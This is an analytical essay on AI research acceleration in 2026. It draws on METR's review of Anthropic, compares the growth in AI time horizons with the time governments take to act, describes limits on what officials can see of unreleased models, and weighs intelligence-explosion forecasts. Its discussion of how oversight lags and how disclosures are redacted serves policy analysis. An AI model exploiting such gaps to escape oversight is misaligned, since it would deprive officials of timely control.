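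Doubling the pace of progress is a large step toward an intelligence explosion. In March 2025, Tom Davidson estimated that an explosion would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in the last year, with people still in charge.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, up from under 1% in February, all under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a model that rated Claude's contribution more generously would make automation seem to rise. A straight line through the two figures passes 50% in February 2027, but two points are a poor basis for a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder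 of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027.

OpenAI's figures show that automation is uneven. In September the company said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) states the company's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that people still set its research priorities. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the systems that run trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

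### How much AI improves while governments act

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a delay of *t* months. The US took about 12 months after Hiroshima to pass the Atomic Energy Act. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow by 2^(12/3.6), or about tenfold, during a delay that long. If models can do 27-hour tasks today, they would then be able to do 270-hour tasks, which take a person nearly seven working weeks.

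The table applies this calculation to actual government delays. The first column of growth figures assumes the slower long-run pace, a doubling about every seven months. The second uses the current doubling time, and the last assumes that progress becomes twice as fast as it is now. The range for the Hugging Face break-in allows for any date in July.

| Delay | Length | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
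|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 to the order restricting it | 3 days | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview to the June executive order | 56 days | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Hugging Face break-in to the September accord | 60–90 days | 1.2–1.3 times | 1.5–1.8 times | 2.1–3.1 times |
| Hugging Face break-in to the accord's first deadlines | 153–183 days | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 times | 7–10 times |
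| Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act | 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over any given period, so long delays matter much more as progress accelerates. An order that takes three days is fast enough at any of these rates, but if a law takes a year, the models it governs would be very different from the ones that prompted it.

These figures do not measure how close an intelligence explosion is. Nobody knows what time horizon a model needs before it can replace a company's programmers, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* expresses doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to that ability. A tenfold rise in time horizon might bring fully automated research, or it might leave AI dependent on people for the same few decisions as before.

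The shorter delays in the table also make the government look faster than it would be at controlling training, because none of the 2026 measures gave officials any power over training. Even the framework for the June order's voluntary tests wasn't ready until August, at least 116 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Suppose the White House task force reports in mid-February 2027 and convinces Trump to take a more ambitious step, requiring government approval for large training runs. He takes 56 days to sign an order, as he did after Mythos, and agencies take another 60 to 90 days to set up the approvals, as they did with the testing framework. Approvals would then begin between about June 8 and July 8, 2027. By that time, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 at the current rate. If Trump needed a new law instead, and Congress took as long as it did after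 Hiroshima, approvals would begin in February 2028.

This example assumes that courts allow the order and companies obey it. It also assumes that officials become convinced in February, which depends partly on what they can see inside the companies.

### What officials can learn about unreleased models

Tests of finished products would give officials little warning of an intelligence explosion, because it could begin with models that a company never sells. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of unreleased models, which METR obtained from the company.

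METR's visit is probably the best public example of what outsiders can learn, but Anthropic kept considerable control over it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR had also planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

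Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster research might bring an intelligence explosion closer. But the company could still show the full report to officials with security clearances. The public does not know whether any have read it.

A company's published report may leave out important doubts. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company said it was plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. An official who had only the public version would not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

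METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold on July 15. If so, the company announced the crossing 118 days later. At the current rate, the time horizon would have roughly doubled in that period, before a government that relied on the announcement had started to decide what to do.

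Anthropic made the announcement in a filing for its sale of shares to the public. US securities law requires companies making such sales to tell investors about important risks, so the government learned something that its AI rules did not require Anthropic to disclose. A company that stayed private could disclose less. Anthropic's threshold comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. Three versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Companies often have good reasons to revise a safety policy, but a government cannot rely on a company's warning if the company can change the threshold for giving it.

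Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could produce the evidence that METR was not allowed to publish, but only up to the date of the request. During an intelligence explosion, documents three months old might be badly out of date. Officials would learn more from compulsory monthly figures on the share of research that AI leads, the scores of the best unreleased model and the computing power it uses for experiments. They would still need their own experts to check the figures, because a company that feared a halt would have reason to understate its progress.

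### How abrupt an explosion would be

Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its Anthropic assessment, thinks a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally, and only algorithmic progress sped up, then it must have tripled in speed for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

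Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and computing power. Without more computing power, researchers have to become four to nine times as productive to make output two to three times as large. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally reported a similar figure, about 12 times.

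If AI already makes researchers ten times as fast, the next model could make them faster still. Cotra argues that naively extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year, but the estimate is very sensitive to METR's result. If the acceleration was 1.4 times, the figure METR got by including all developers, the same reasoning requires algorithmic progress to rise by 1.8 times and labor by only about 3.2 times.

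METR's findings also led the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to change its forecasts. Attributing 80% of a 90% speed-up to AI gives an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.7 times, which the group considers five months ahead of its original scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed this much because of one report, most of whose evidence is secret, so they could change back just as quickly.

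The strongest evidence against a fast explosion comes from how AI performs in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's data with measurements from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts overstated the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, giving a figure 33 times the one measured at OpenAI and 41 times the one measured at Google. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes. That limit was also growing much more slowly than forecast.

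Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, which would explain some of the difference. Some of the tasks that employees gave to AI may also have been impossible. And an unreliable agent can still save a researcher a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to spot. So AI could be speeding up research at Anthropic as much as METR believes while still failing at many of the tasks Naam describes. But full automation would require much better reliability, because nobody would be there to catch the mistakes.

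Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also cautions that the three measures on which it saw faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can automatically check answers and use them for training. Progress may not have sped up as much in work where good judgment is harder to score.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between these two. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. After reading METR's report, he concluded that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold researchers back. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but "far from inevitable".

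The acceleration at Anthropic counts against the most extreme version of the chip argument, that extra researchers are almost useless without faster growth in computing power. It does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace. For example, if a quarter of research time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers can only make the work four times as fast. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, which companies cannot train until they have more chips. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

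Institutions could also slow an intelligence explosion. Managers may insist on checking each model before it trains the next, as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would require, and a company may stop work after an accident, as OpenAI did in September. But competition gives companies a reason to shorten these checks, and government procedures are slow too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that at ten times the historical pace, the Manhattan Project would have taken three months from its launch to Hiroshima. It compares the effect to technology advancing at its normal speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

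A limit set by chips would therefore help governments but not solve the problem. If progress reached four times today's pace and stayed there, AI would improve as much in the 56 days between Mythos Preview and the June order as it now does in 224 days, and the time horizon would grow about fourfold.

Under the fastest of these forecasts, the training approvals in the earlier example would come too late. The AI Futures Project's main model, adjusted to match METR's findings, gives a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, several months before the approvals could begin. Its simpler extrapolation of AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027. An executive order in force by early July might come shortly before that, but AI would probably be doing most of the research before then. If OpenAI's target of March 2028 is more accurate, approvals could begin eight or nine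 months ahead of it under an executive order, and about one month ahead under a new law.
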